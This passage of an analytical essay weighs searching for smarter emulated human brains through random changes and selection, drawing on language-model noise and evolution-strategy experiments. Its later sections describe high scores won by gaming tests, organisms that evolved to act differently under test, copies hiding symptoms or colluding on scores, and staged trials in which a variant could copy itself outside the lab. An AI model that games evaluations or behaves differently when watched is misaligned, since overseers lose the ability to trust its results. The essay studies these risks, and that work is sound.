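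One way to avoid running the whole committee is to train a single model on its answers. Gan and Isola did this with a model of 1.5 billion weights, whose score on GSM8K rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the committee's 76.4%. *Iterative RandOpt* uses the newly trained model as the starting point for another batch of random changes, much like the next round of a search on emulations. The equivalent for emulated people would be for a fresh copy of the baseline to study the best variants' worked solutions. It could learn their methods, but probably wouldn't gain their speed or better memory.

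### Winners with narrow talents

Most of the winning language models were specialists. Gan and Isola scored 500 altered copies on seven tasks covering math, programming, stories and chemistry, then compared how the copies ranked on each task. The average correlation between the rankings fell as model size increased, and the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

That would be a problem for anyone selecting for general intelligence. Suppose half of all blind changes improved any given ability, and the effects on different abilities were independent. Then only one change in 128, or about eight variants out of 1,000, would improve all seven abilities. If gains in one ability usually came at the expense of another, even fewer would.

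Human brains might behave differently. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that some differences between brains affect many abilities together. If blind changes to an emulation altered the same features, some of the helpful ones could improve many abilities at once. But these correlations, like the one between brain size and ability, come from people who grew up with their differences, and they may not hold for changes to an adult brain.

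A variant that was better at mathematics but worse at putting stories in order could still do useful work for an employer, provided somebody had checked what else had become worse. It would make a poor baseline for the next round of changes, though, because the losses could accumulate along with the gains.

### Good copies that the search misses

A round can also contain good copies that the experimenters don't find. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař tested this on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights playing Countdown, to see whether a search confined to a few directions of change could do as well as a broader one with the same total number of queries to the model. Lžičař chose the copies before looking at the final test.

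Searches confined to a few fixed directions did better than the broader search in two of four test windows and worse in the other two. Choosing copies by their scores on the final test gave better results, so there were better copies than the ones the search selected. Nobody could choose copies this way in real use, because the problems that matter would not have arrived yet.

The audit covers only one model and one game. It doesn't overturn the finding that many altered copies of large models do well, but it weakens the case that a quick search will find the best of them. Someone improving an emulation therefore needs more than a high share of helpful changes. They also need tests that can identify the good variants.

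### From language models to brains

Brains might resemble large language models in this respect. A human brain has about 5,000 times as many synapses as the largest model in the noise experiment had weights, and larger models tolerated the noise better. Gan and Isola also mention the Baldwin effect, an old idea in biology that evolution tends to produce starting points from which animals can quickly learn what they need. If evolution and experience have left a brain close to many useful specialties, some blind changes might produce one.

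Size may be a poor guide to how often a random change helps, however. The larger language models were also more capable to begin with. As the models grew, the gains from random changes eventually shrank, because there was less left to improve. A brain of 170 trillion synapses is far outside the range anyone has tested.

A smaller experiment by Gan and Isola suggests where blind changes might help. They made 1,000 randomly changed copies of a simple network for continuing curves, then looked for copies that were good at continuing straight lines. When the network was untrained, they found none. When it had been trained on many shapes, including waves and lines, they found many. When it had been trained only on lines, it was already nearly perfect, so random changes could not improve it.

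An adult has learned many things, like the network trained on many shapes, but an expert working in their own field may be more like the network trained only on lines. If so, blind changes would help most with tasks the person had hardly practiced, and a few weeks of practice might bring the same improvement with less risk.

Some of the gains may also come from abilities that the models already had. Gan and Isola examined 1,319 word problems. In 12.3% of them, the original model had gotten the answer wrong and the altered copies, voting together, got it right. In another 19.0%, the original had found the right answer but had written it in a form that the marking program rejected. So about three-fifths of the newly correct answers came from better formatting.

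Random noise can also bring out abilities in models trained to do badly on purpose, as earlier researchers had found. Gan and Isola doubt that this explains their results, partly because the Olmo base model improved and its training data and methods are public. They leave open how far random changes can improve a model beyond what it could already do.

Something similar could happen with a person. A variant might score higher because it was less nervous in tests or read the instructions more carefully. An employer might value that, and repeated rounds could remove more such handicaps. But the gains would run out once the variant was using all the ability the original person already had, so they would be weak evidence that the search could produce a mind beyond the human range.

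Signals also travel differently in brains and language models. A language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, and most modern designs rescale the signals along the way, which helps keep small errors from growing. Brain activity circulates continuously, so a disturbance can build up, at worst into a seizure. The same amount of noise might therefore do more harm in a brain, even one with far more connections.

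Language models are also easy to test. Gan and Isola searched 2,000 altered copies in 3.2 minutes using 200 chips, with a computer marking the answers. Testing 1,000 variants of an emulated brain in 100 one-hour sessions each would take 100,000 subjective hours, or about eleven years of experience. There is also no answer key for much of what an employer would want to know, such as whether the variant is still sensible and honest.

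Researchers could run a test on the simulated fly without waiting for a human emulation. They could alter its synapses at random by 1%, 5% or 10%, rather than shuffling its neurons' partners, then count how many versions did as well as the original and how many did better. The result would be based on real brain wiring, but it would be weak evidence about human reasoning. It would also cover only behavior that needs no learning, because that simulation did not learn.

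The comparison is weakest for learning. Gan and Isola left each altered model's weights alone while testing it, so the noise had its full effect from the first problem. An emulated brain has to keep changing its synapses, and a blind change may alter the rules for doing so. Suppose such a change made one class of synapses strengthen by an extra 1% each subjective day, and nothing in the brain corrected the error. After an hour the excess would be about 0.04%, too small for any test to detect. After a month it would be 35%, and after a year those synapses would be nearly 38 times as strong as they should be.

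Real neurons have ways of correcting such drift, which might work here too. The hundred test sessions would not show whether they do if the experimenters restart each variant from its saved state before every session, because no copy would accumulate more than an hour of faulty learning. To find out, the experimenters would have to keep some copies running for subjective months.

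## Testing the copies, and what a test can miss

A search can keep only the improvements that its tests detect, and many useful ones would be small. A change might make a variant better than the baseline by 0.1 standard deviations of human ability, or 1.5 points on an IQ scale. Nobody would notice this in conversation, but ten such gains could add up to 15 points. To detect a gain this small, the experimenters have to remove other causes of score differences between copies, then average out the remaining luck.

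### Starting from the same moment

Practice alone could hide a gain of that size. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of software that writes test questions, people who retake a mental test score on average 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations higher on the same questions and 0.22 to 0.23 higher on a different version. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* cites an analysis in which scores rose until about the third attempt and then seemed to level off.

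Restarting both copies from the same saved state before every session removes this problem. The experimenters might choose a state saved after the person had taken several practice tests, because otherwise a variant could score higher just by getting used to the format sooner.

The two copies also start in the same mood, so the scores measure the change's effect only in that mood. A change that works like a stimulant might help a tired person but make a rested one jittery. A safer test would start both copies from each of several saved states, including a tired one and a bored one.

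That leaves chance events inside the model, such as whether a synapse passes on a given signal. A computer takes such events from a random number generator, so the experimenters can give both copies the same random numbers. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tried this with a simulated economy, comparing a version with a universal basic income to one without. The two versions' results mostly correlated at above 0.9 across 22 sets of random numbers. In one comparison, the estimated fall in wealth inequality was the same whether or not the versions shared random numbers, but only the runs that shared them were precise enough to distinguish that fall from chance.

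If two versions' scores are equally noisy and have a correlation of ρ, matching multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts that variance to a tenth. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports 38-fold and threefold reductions in the number of runs needed to study a program that prevents deaths from bleeding after childbirth. Matching worked less well for maternal deaths, which the program directly reduced, than for births.

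Matching can also fail because many simulations take random numbers in order from a single list. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a vaccine that has no effect. If the simulation uses a number to check whether the vaccine worked, every later event gets a different number than it would have without the vaccine. The paper's remedy is to compute each random number from the identity of the event. In an emulation, an event could be identified by the synapse where it happens and the time.

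Even this might not help much with a brain, because a small change could send two copies' thoughts in different directions within seconds, leaving them with few events in common. Experimenters should therefore measure how closely the scores match before counting on any savings.

### How accurate a test can be

The accuracy of a test is the correlation between variants' scores and their true ability. It depends on the noise in one session, the number of sessions and how much the variants really differ:

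accuracy = s / √(s² + e²/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true effects of the changes, e is the noise in one session and n is the number of sessions. Averaging n sessions reduces the noise to e/√n, the standard error.

For the round of 1,000 variants, assume that one session's noise is 0.5 standard deviations of human ability and the spread is 0.1. The spread is closer to a guess, but the noise figure has some support. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) describes research on tasks such as vocabulary and reasoning. People's scores varied from one occasion to another by a median of 0.54 times as much as scores varied between people, with a range of 0.28 to 0.78. Other researchers found a median of 0.46. Some of that variation comes from mood and tiredness, so an emulation restarted from one saved state might be less noisy.

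| Sessions per variant | Standard error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.97 |

The example uses 100 sessions because a gain of 0.1 is then two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Halving the noise would reduce the number of sessions needed to 25.

A variant whose true gain is exactly 0.1 will score above the 0.1 threshold only half the time, so the experimenters would miss half of such variants. If none of the 1,000 changes had any effect, about 23 variants would still pass by luck. To catch 90% of the variants with a true gain of 0.1 without raising this false-positive rate, the experimenters would need about 270 sessions per variant.

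The baseline's score is also noisy. If the baseline were also tested in only 100 sessions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.07. But the experimenters can compare all 1,000 variants with the same baseline scores, so it is practical to test the baseline 10,000 times and make its error negligible. Matching the random numbers then helps less, because it reduces the number of sessions needed only if the correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, 20 matched sessions per variant would be as precise as 100 unmatched ones.

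Tests that work well on people may be nearly useless on variants, because variants differ from each other much less than people do. Among people, whose spread is 1 by definition, a single session with the same noise would have an accuracy of 0.89. *Ultra-brief Assessment of Working Memory Capacity* found that short memory tasks on a phone reached a reliability of more than 0.7 after three sittings, or about three minutes per task. A reliability of 0.7 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.84. Among variants that differ a tenth as much as people do, the same three minutes of testing would have an accuracy of about 0.15.

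### What an hour cannot measure

An hour of testing is enough to measure how much someone can hold in mind or how well they solve puzzles, but it is a much weaker measure of their judgment or their ability to do original research. Vaughan and Birney give the example of a bank that hires graduates with excellent test scores, then finds that their work varies widely from person to person and from month to month. They point out that tests reward a short burst of full concentration on separate questions, while most jobs involve problems that change as people work on them.

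Running more sessions can't fix a mismatch between the test and the job. Suppose the variants' true scores on an hour-long test correlate at 0.5 with the research ability an employer wants. After 100 sessions, their measured scores correlate with that ability at 0.45. After 400 sessions the correlation is 0.49, and no number of sessions can raise it above 0.5. Past a certain point, the experimenters would do better to spend their hours on a more realistic test.

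Realistic tests take a long time, though. If the only way to judge researchers is to let them finish a six-month project, each round takes at least six subjective months, no matter how many variants run at once. At five times human speed, that is about five weeks of real time, so ten rounds take a year. A project's outcome also depends on luck, so one project per variant might not be enough.

This slowness could make the search safer. Unaltered emulations running at the same speed would have years of their own time to watch the search and step in. But the protection applies only to traits that take months to measure. With enough hardware to run all 100,000 sessions at once, a search based on hour-long tests could finish a round in little more than a subjective hour. An operator in a hurry would therefore be tempted to select for whatever was quickest to measure.

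Experimenters could test some of the judgment that goes into research, without waiting for outcomes, by starting a copy from an old saved state. The copy would know nothing about what happened after the state was saved, so they could ask it to forecast events whose outcomes they already know. They could also give it research problems that others had since solved, and see whether it chose a promising approach. These tests would not measure the persistence needed to spend a year on a problem.

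### Screening in stages

Testing every variant 100 times would waste most of the effort on variants that are clearly no good. A variant that has lost one standard deviation of ability will usually show it in one session, because the loss is twice the session's noise. Experimenters can therefore drop badly impaired variants almost at once, which also shortens any suffering those copies experience.

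If all 1,000 variants function, the experimenters could then give each of them ten sessions, and give the 200 highest scorers another 90. This takes 28,000 hours, instead of the 100,000 needed to give every variant all 100 sessions. But an unlucky early score could eliminate a good variant. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the assumed spread of 0.1, the best variant has about an 85% chance of getting through the first stage. Keeping the top 300 raises this to about 92%, but takes 9,000 more hours.

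The finalists are then tested on new tasks, in case their earlier scores were lucky. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much the results of such retesting can vary. It repeated Gan and Isola's noise experiment with 18 language models and retested 20 altered copies of each. On grade-school math, an average of 20% of these copies counted as experts, but the share was 87% for two of the models and 3% or less for ten.

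The final comparison also has to be fine enough to show small differences. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a team that used a language model as a judge to choose between two versions of another model. The judge picked each version 61 times, so the team treated them as equal and kept the one already in use. But on a test of 1,359 factual questions, there were 124 that only the discarded version got right and 85 that only the kept version got right. The kept version had lost some of its earlier knowledge, which didn't show up in the judge's verdicts on the style and quality of open-ended answers.

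### High scores for the wrong reasons

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms produced high scores but not the results they wanted. One algorithm was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program and was scored on whether the numbers in the output were in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

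Another case looked more like real ability. Researchers wanted to evolve simple neural networks that could learn which foods were poisonous. Some networks did very well while ignoring nearly everything about the food. The researchers had been alternating edible and poisonous items, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had worked last time. When they shuffled the order, the trick stopped working.

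An emulated variant could succeed in similar ways without meaning to cheat. It might be quicker to guess what kind of answer a marker likes, or more willing to write confidently about things it didn't understand. New kinds of task would expose some of this, since a variant with better reasoning should keep most of its lead when the format changes. It would also help to read the variant's work, because in several of the stories the scores looked good until somebody watched what the winners were doing.

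### Losses that the score leaves out

A variant may do better on the test because it has become worse at something else. Experiments on language models have given conflicting results about how serious this problem is. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Countdown with evolution strategies. The model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 steps, but its score on an unrelated commonsense reasoning test kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its peak. When they trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning, its score on the unrelated test held steady.

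*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found similar evidence. It measured how much training on one task shifted a model's answers on other tasks, divided by the shift on the trained task. On average, this ratio was 2.34 times as high for evolution strategies as for reinforcement learning.

But Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. They think the earlier losses in Abdi and colleagues' work came from training too closely on only 200 problems. If Ba and colleagues are right, experimenters could avoid much of the damage to emulations by using a large and varied set of tasks and stopping when the gains level off.

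Ba and colleagues also found that the larger changes to a model's weights accounted for the improvement, and that most of the small changes could be removed without affecting it. A similar clean-up might work on an emulation. Once a variant had won, the experimenters could undo parts of its change one at a time and keep only the parts that helped, which would reduce needless changes to the brain.

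To find losses, the experimenters have to test abilities they aren't trying to improve. If they test 20 of these and treat a drop of two standard errors as a warning, about one in three harmless variants will set off a false alarm, so they would need to retest a variant before rejecting it.

Small losses are harder to catch. A drop of 0.05 standard deviations in some ability is one standard error after 100 sessions, so it would usually go unnoticed. If it happened in each of 20 rounds, the person would have lost a full standard deviation. Since each winner becomes the new baseline, comparing each winner only with the previous one would never show the total loss. The experimenters should keep the original saved state and compare every winner with that as well.

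### Harm that takes months to appear

Some harm, such as damage from a fault in the learning rules, might appear slowly. To catch it, the finalists would have to live for months with ordinary work, sleep and company, and take tests at intervals. Unaltered copies would have to do the same, because an emulation might deteriorate even without changes. Hanson suggested in 1994 that uploads might go mad in some unknown way after a few hundred or thousand subjective years.

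Long trials use a lot of experience, and a few of them prove little. Suppose 30 copies of a finalist each live for a year and all stay well. A change that drove one copy in ten mad within a year would still give this result about 4% of the time. Those 30 years are nearly three times as much experience as the entire round of 100,000 one-hour sessions. The trial also wouldn't show whether the change causes harm in the second year. For long jobs, an employer might have to limit each copy to the period already tested and then start a fresh one.

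### Copies that know what is at stake

Programs have evolved to behave differently in a test than outside it, without any understanding of what a test is. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while but then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to copy themselves more slowly in the test than outside it.

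The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms that survived were those that stopped copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Ofria then made the inputs match the normal environment. The next survivors only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so they had a fair chance of seeming slow in the test and being fast afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of organisms copied itself in the normal environment and removing any line that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

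An emulated person would understand the test from the start. A variant who knows that the experimenters will delete the losers has a reason to cheat, hide symptoms and say it feels fine. It might also panic and do badly. Vaughan and Birney point out that people concentrate hardest when a job is at stake, which makes test scores a poor guide to everyday work. This would be a much bigger problem if the variant's life were at stake.

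The variants are all copies of the same person, who may have thought about the tests before the experimenters saved the brain state. That person could have decided, for example, that every copy should aim for the same middling score so that none would clearly lose, which would make the scores suspiciously similar.

Experimenters could compare how a variant behaves in an obvious test with how it behaves when it thinks it is doing ordinary work. They could also tell some copies that nothing depends on the result, though a copy that understood the project might not believe them. They could avoid both deceptions by promising to store rejected copies rather than delete them, and keeping the promise. Another option is to start from a state saved before the person knew about the tests, but then the copies could hardly have agreed to take them.

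Fear of deletion could also influence which variants win. If the variants that most want to survive try hardest, the search will select for that desire along with ability. After several rounds, the winning variant might be very determined to do well on tests and care less than the original did about anything else.

### How selection for intelligence could change values

The hardest failure to detect in the search would probably be a change in a person's values, which include what they care about, whom they feel loyal to and what they would refuse to do. A variant that has lost its memory fails a memory test, but one that has stopped caring about other people may still know exactly what a caring person would say. A cleverer variant would be better at knowing what to say.

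Chemicals like dopamine affect motivation as well as thought, so a change that makes a copy more intelligent may also alter what it wants. The experimenters would understand too little about the brain to pick out the changes that affect only intelligence, and altered motives would not lower a copy's score on an intelligence test.

Some shifts in values would not affect a copy's test score, so they could go in any direction and would partly cancel out over many rounds. Others would raise the score, and selection would push these in the same direction every round. For example, an obsessive or ruthlessly competitive variant might do better than one who cared about the other copies.

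Over a long search, shifts that always go in the same direction add up to much more than shifts in random directions. Suppose each round shifts some trait, such as compassion, by 0.1 standard deviations of the human range. If the direction is random, the typical total shift after 25 rounds is 0.5 standard deviations, which would leave most people well within the ordinary range. If the direction is always the same, the total is 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take someone from average compassion to the lowest 1% of people.

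The choice of people could make matters worse. A destructive scan would attract volunteers with an unusual tolerance for risk. The emulations willing to run the search on themselves would be those who weren't horrified by making many damaged copies. Neither group seems especially likely to be careful about preserving its values.

### Going slowly and stopping early

One proposed remedy is to leave long intervals between rounds, so that each improved mind has time to study the procedure and find ways to reduce further changes in values before anyone makes the next variants. The hope is that the search reaches a mind able to improve itself safely before its values have changed too much.

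An improved mind that had come to care less about kindness might not regard this as a fault when judging its own values. The experimenters could therefore ask the original person and the winners of earlier rounds to review each new winner. An earlier winner would be only slightly less able than the new one, so it might follow the new one's reasoning better than the original could. But each reviewer could approve a small change, and these could add up to a large one, so the original would still need a say.

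The other remedy is to stop early. The experimenters would aim for minds only somewhat cleverer than people, then have those minds work on a safer way forward, which might mean designing an artificial intelligence from scratch. In the example above, stopping after four rounds would limit a steady shift to 0.4 standard deviations. It would also limit the gain in intelligence, and nobody knows how large a gain that work would need.

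Readers of these proposals have disagreed about how bad a change in values would be. Some expect the result to be tolerable because the search begins with a human being, whose values change throughout life, and because older people have always complained about the values of the young. But ordinary values change through experience and argument, usually among other people who object when someone becomes cruel, while a blind change to the brain could remove a feeling overnight.

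Others think that an almost human mind could be worse than a completely alien one, because it might still want people around and enjoy power but feel no compassion. The reply is that much depends on how the mind has changed. A powerful mind that cared a little less about friendship and a little more about beauty could still provide plenty of both, since most aims don't directly conflict. This reply is much less reassuring if the mind lacks compassion and enjoys cruelty.

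Intelligence is also different from good sense, so a search might make someone much better at solving problems without making them more inclined to question their own plans. Raising intelligence shouldn't make people less sensible, but limited ability may be part of what keeps a person's mistakes small.

Critics have also suggested emulating several people who could watch one another, which would make it harder for one person's changed values to go unnoticed unless they all underwent the same change. Another suggested alternative is for parents to select embryos for genes linked to intelligence before anyone is scanned. This would take a generation and offer smaller gains, but it would probably produce far fewer damaged minds than blind changes to adults, because the children's brains would develop from existing human genes.

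### Pressure to accept risky changes

Going slowly and stopping early will help only if everyone able to run such a search agrees to do both. Shulman explains that agreement may be difficult because, if people can copy emulated workers freely, competition could push wages down to the cost of the hardware they run on. A group of emulations with even a modest advantage in productivity could then outbid the others for computers, and the losers could no longer afford to run.

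In that situation, a group that refused a change because it risked its members' sanity or values could lose out to one that accepted it. This could lead to a result that nobody wanted. Shulman warns that over time the population could become one that earlier people and emulations would consider worthless. He thinks emulations would have reason to set up some form of global coordination to prevent this, and that carefully choosing and testing the earliest emulations might offer the best chance of a good outcome.

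An employer would have some reason to resist changes that hurt its business, such as those that made a brilliant employee steal. But it would care mostly about loyalty and reliable work. A variant that had lost its sense of humor, or its interest in its own children, could be just as profitable as before.

### Testing a copy's loyalties

Shulman proposes using copies to check an emulation's values. Before relying on an emulation, its owners would put copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and would observe the emulation's software directly. If the results were good, they would make as many copies as they needed from the same saved state and delete each one after a limited time, before its experiences could change its values.

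Staged situations are probably the most useful test. The experimenters could let a variant discover a way to read its rivals' answers, or to copy itself to a computer outside the laboratory, and see what it does. They could repeat the situation with small changes, each time using a copy that had never seen it before. But if a variant would betray its employer in one situation out of 1,000, the experimenters would need to test it in about 3,000 different situations to have a 95% chance of seeing a betrayal at least once.

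The experimenters could record every neuron, but if they didn't understand how the brain worked, they wouldn't know which activity amounted to disloyalty. They could still show the variant and the baseline the same distressing scene and compare how their brains responded. A large difference would be a reason for more tests, although a harmless change could also cause one.

Testing copies suits a single saved state better than a search for improved minds. Once the owners have tested a state thoroughly, the results apply to every copy of it. Each round of a search produces a new mind, so the owners would have to test each winner from scratch. An operator under pressure to keep up with competitors would be tempted to test less each time.

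In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that the costs might be higher than Shulman assumed. He thought Shulman was picturing a mind's values as something like a small file that could stay the same while the rest of the mind changed. In a large mind, values may be mixed up with everything else, and finding and removing differences between copies "might in general be quite expensive". Hanson added that evolution and culture had long shaped people to be loyal members of teams, so pushing them further would probably make them worse in some other way, such as less mentally agile.

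Hanson was writing about loyalty among huge groups of copies, not about the search for more intelligent ones. But if he is right that values are hard to separate from the rest of a mind, changes that raise intelligence are more likely to alter values, and repairing those values is more likely to reduce intelligence. The experimenters might have to reject many of their most intelligent variants instead of correcting them.

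Hanson's reply also gives a reason to worry less. He argued that people with different values already work together through property rights, contracts and trade, so emulations wouldn't need to share values to cooperate. An employer doesn't usually need to know what its accountants care about most deeply, as long as they follow the law and someone checks the books. This could also work for a variant whose values had shifted somewhat, if it was only slightly cleverer than the people checking on it. It would be much less reliable after many successful rounds, when the variant might understand the books better than any of its checkers.

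## How much improvement selection could deliver

Most blind changes would probably do some harm, so the average variant in a round would be worse than the baseline. The search makes progress only if the best variant stands far enough above that average. Animal breeders use a formula to predict how much they will gain by breeding from the best of a herd, and a version of it works for emulations:

expected gain = average effect + i(N) × accuracy × spread

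The average effect is how much a typical change in the round raises or lowers ability. Spread and accuracy mean the same as in the testing calculations. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, i(N) is the number of standard deviations by which the highest of N scores is expected to exceed their average.

The formula includes accuracy because a high score never comes entirely from ability. If the accuracy is 0.7 and a variant scores two standard deviations above the average of its round, its true ability is probably about 1.4 standard deviations above average. The rest of its lead comes from luck or from being good at that kind of test.

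### One round with assumed numbers

Suppose the average effect is −0.5 and the spread is 0.3, both in standard deviations of human ability, and the accuracy is 0.7. All three figures are guesses.

| Variants in the round | i(N) | Expected gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | +0.52 |

With ten variants, even the one selected is worse than the baseline. With about 70, the selected variant matches the baseline, and with 1,000 it is better by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 3 IQ points.

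The spread here is three times the spread assumed in the testing example because these changes are larger. With this spread, 100 sessions would measure performance on the test itself with an accuracy of about 0.99. The assumed accuracy is only 0.7 because the test may measure something rather different from the ability the experimenters want.

Adding variants soon brings diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 variants to a million adds 0.34, while a perfect test of the original 1,000 would add 0.29. The result also depends heavily on the guesses, as these figures for 1,000 variants show.

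| Changed assumption | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| None | +0.18 |
| Average effect of −0.1 | +0.58 |
| Average effect of −1 | −0.32 |
| Spread of 0.1 | −0.27 |
| Spread of 0.5 | +0.63 |
| Accuracy of 0.4 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy of 0.9 | +0.38 |

The experimenters can control some of this by choosing the size of the changes. Suppose that in Fisher's model, ability falls with the square of the distance from the best design. Halving the size of the changes then cuts the average harm to a quarter but the spread only to half. If the accuracy stays at 0.7, the best size for 1,000 variants is about two-thirds of the original, which raises the gain to 0.23. With changes a third of the original size, even ten variants could give a gain of about 0.05. In practice the accuracy would fall somewhat, because smaller effects are harder to measure.

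### When the effects do not follow a bell curve

Some changes would probably leave a variant unable to function at all, so the calculation should include only the survivors. If half of the 1,000 fail, the remaining 500 still give an expected gain of 0.14. If nine in ten fail, the gain drops to 0.03.

Including the failures can make the formula far too optimistic. Suppose 900 variants match the assumptions above, and the other 100 are worse by a further five standard deviations. The overall average falls to −1, but the spread rises from 0.3 to about 1.5. Purely because the badly damaged variants widen the spread, the formula then predicts a gain of about 2.5 standard deviations, or 37 IQ points, when the true expected gain is about 0.17.

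The upper end of the distribution matters most and is the hardest part to learn about. If no single change could raise ability by more than 0.1 standard deviations, a million variants could not produce the 0.52 in the table. If instead one change in 10,000 raised ability by a full standard deviation, a round of 1,000 variants would have about a 10% chance of including such a change, and a round of a million would include about 100. Large rounds would then improve ability much more than the bell curve implies. Experimenters who had tested only 1,000 variants could hardly tell these two situations apart.

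### Why the top score is too high

The winner of a round will usually be less able than its score suggests, because variants that score above their true ability are more likely to come top.

In the example, the best of 1,000 variants should score about 0.89 above the baseline, although its true gain is only 0.18. This assumes that the average variant loses as much on the test as it does in ability. The best of ten variants should score 0.16 above the baseline but would really be 0.18 below it, so the experimenters would replace the baseline with a worse variant.

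They can correct for this if they know the accuracy. The best estimate of a variant's true effect is the average effect plus accuracy² × (score − average effect). For the top score of 0.89, that gives −0.5 + 0.49 × 1.39, which is 0.18.

Retesting the winner corrects only for the part of its score that came from luck, and averaging over 100 sessions has already removed nearly all of that. Most of the error comes from the difference between what the test measures and the ability itself. The winner would therefore score about 0.87 on the retest, and measuring the true gain would require a more realistic test.

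### Copying the ablest person instead

An employer who wants cleverer emulations could more easily scan and copy a cleverer person. The same formula applies, with an average effect of zero and a much larger spread of 1, because people differ more than variants do. If the test has an accuracy of 0.7, the top scorer among 1,000 people should be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average person. That is roughly twelve times the gain from one round with 1,000 variants.

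Hanson expects the emulation economy to rely on this kind of selection. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of *The Age of Em*, he thinks a few hundred to a thousand people will supply all the emulations, most of them from the most productive people alive. He compares the resulting workers to Olympic gold medalists, billionaires and heads of state.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson pointed out that the copy with the best average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than the best copy for that task. An employer could therefore do better by choosing a different person for each job than by searching at length for one person who is good at everything.

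But the number of people to choose from is limited. Picking the best of a million people instead of the best of 1,000 would add about 1.1 standard deviations, about the same as six rounds at 0.18 each. Someone that able may also be harder to improve by altering copies. If the most able people's brains are already closer to the best design, a random change of a given size is less likely to help them.

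### Repeated rounds

If each round added 0.18 standard deviations, ten rounds would add 1.8, or 27 IQ points. Gains add up like this when each round fixes a separate weakness and leaves plenty of others to fix. If the gains shrink by a constant percentage from one round to the next, the total approaches a limit.

| Shrinkage per round | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
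| None | 1.8 | 9.0 | None |
| 5% | 1.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Nobody knows which row would apply to a brain, or whether the shrinkage would be steady, but there are reasons to expect some shrinkage. The easiest improvements tend to come first, and later changes may conflict with earlier ones. As the baseline gets better, there is also more for a random change to damage.

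Language models show this last effect. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a model with 7 billion weights for 500 rounds, once on small Sudoku puzzles and once on Countdown. At intervals they added random noise to copies of the model and tested them. At the start, the noise barely changed the average score. After 100 rounds it consistently lowered the score, and after 500 rounds the altered Sudoku copies scored several standard deviations below the unaltered model. In the formula, the average effect had become much worse relative to the spread.

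The test also stops being useful once a variant answers every question correctly. The experimenters then need harder questions, and eventually they may need ones they couldn't answer themselves. Problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as proving mathematical theorems, would help.

A test that only partly measures the intended ability would also overstate the improvement by more each round. In the example, each winner scores 0.87 standard deviations higher on a retest but is only 0.18 better in the intended ability. After ten rounds, the test would show a gain of 8.7 standard deviations, while the real gain would be 1.8.

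Before anyone emulates a human brain, researchers could learn a good deal about how the gains from selection shrink over repeated rounds. With an emulated mouse that could learn, they could run 20 rounds of selection for solving mazes and see whether the later rounds still helped. If they didn't, that would be a bad sign for selection in human emulations. Continued gains in mice would be only weak evidence that human emulations would also keep improving, since human brains may have less room for improvement.

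### Learning from every variant

Keeping only the best variant from each round discards most of the information gained by testing. The tenth-best of 1,000 variants probably contains a useful change too, and even the worst provides some evidence about which changes to avoid.

In the example, the ten best variants should have an average true gain of about 0.06. They all come from the same scan, so the experimenters can apply all ten changes to one copy. If the changes don't interfere with one another, the total gain is about 0.6, compared with 0.18 for the winner alone. Applying each change at half strength would raise the total to about 1.5, because it keeps half of each benefit but only a quarter of each harm. Real changes would interfere to some extent, so this is an upper estimate.

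Evolution strategies take this idea further by using every variant. In the simple version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used on language models, each round goes as follows:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to every weight of each copy.
2. Test all the copies.
3. Convert each copy's reward to Z, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the round's average.
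4. Multiply each copy's noise by its Z, average the results and add a small multiple of that average to the original model.

In symbols, the update is

Δθ = (α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where θ stands for the model's weights, εᵢ for the noise in copy i and α for the size of the step. A copy with a below-average score has a negative Z, so the update moves the model away from that copy's changes. The helpful parts of the noise point in roughly the same direction and add up, while the rest points in all directions and largely cancels out.

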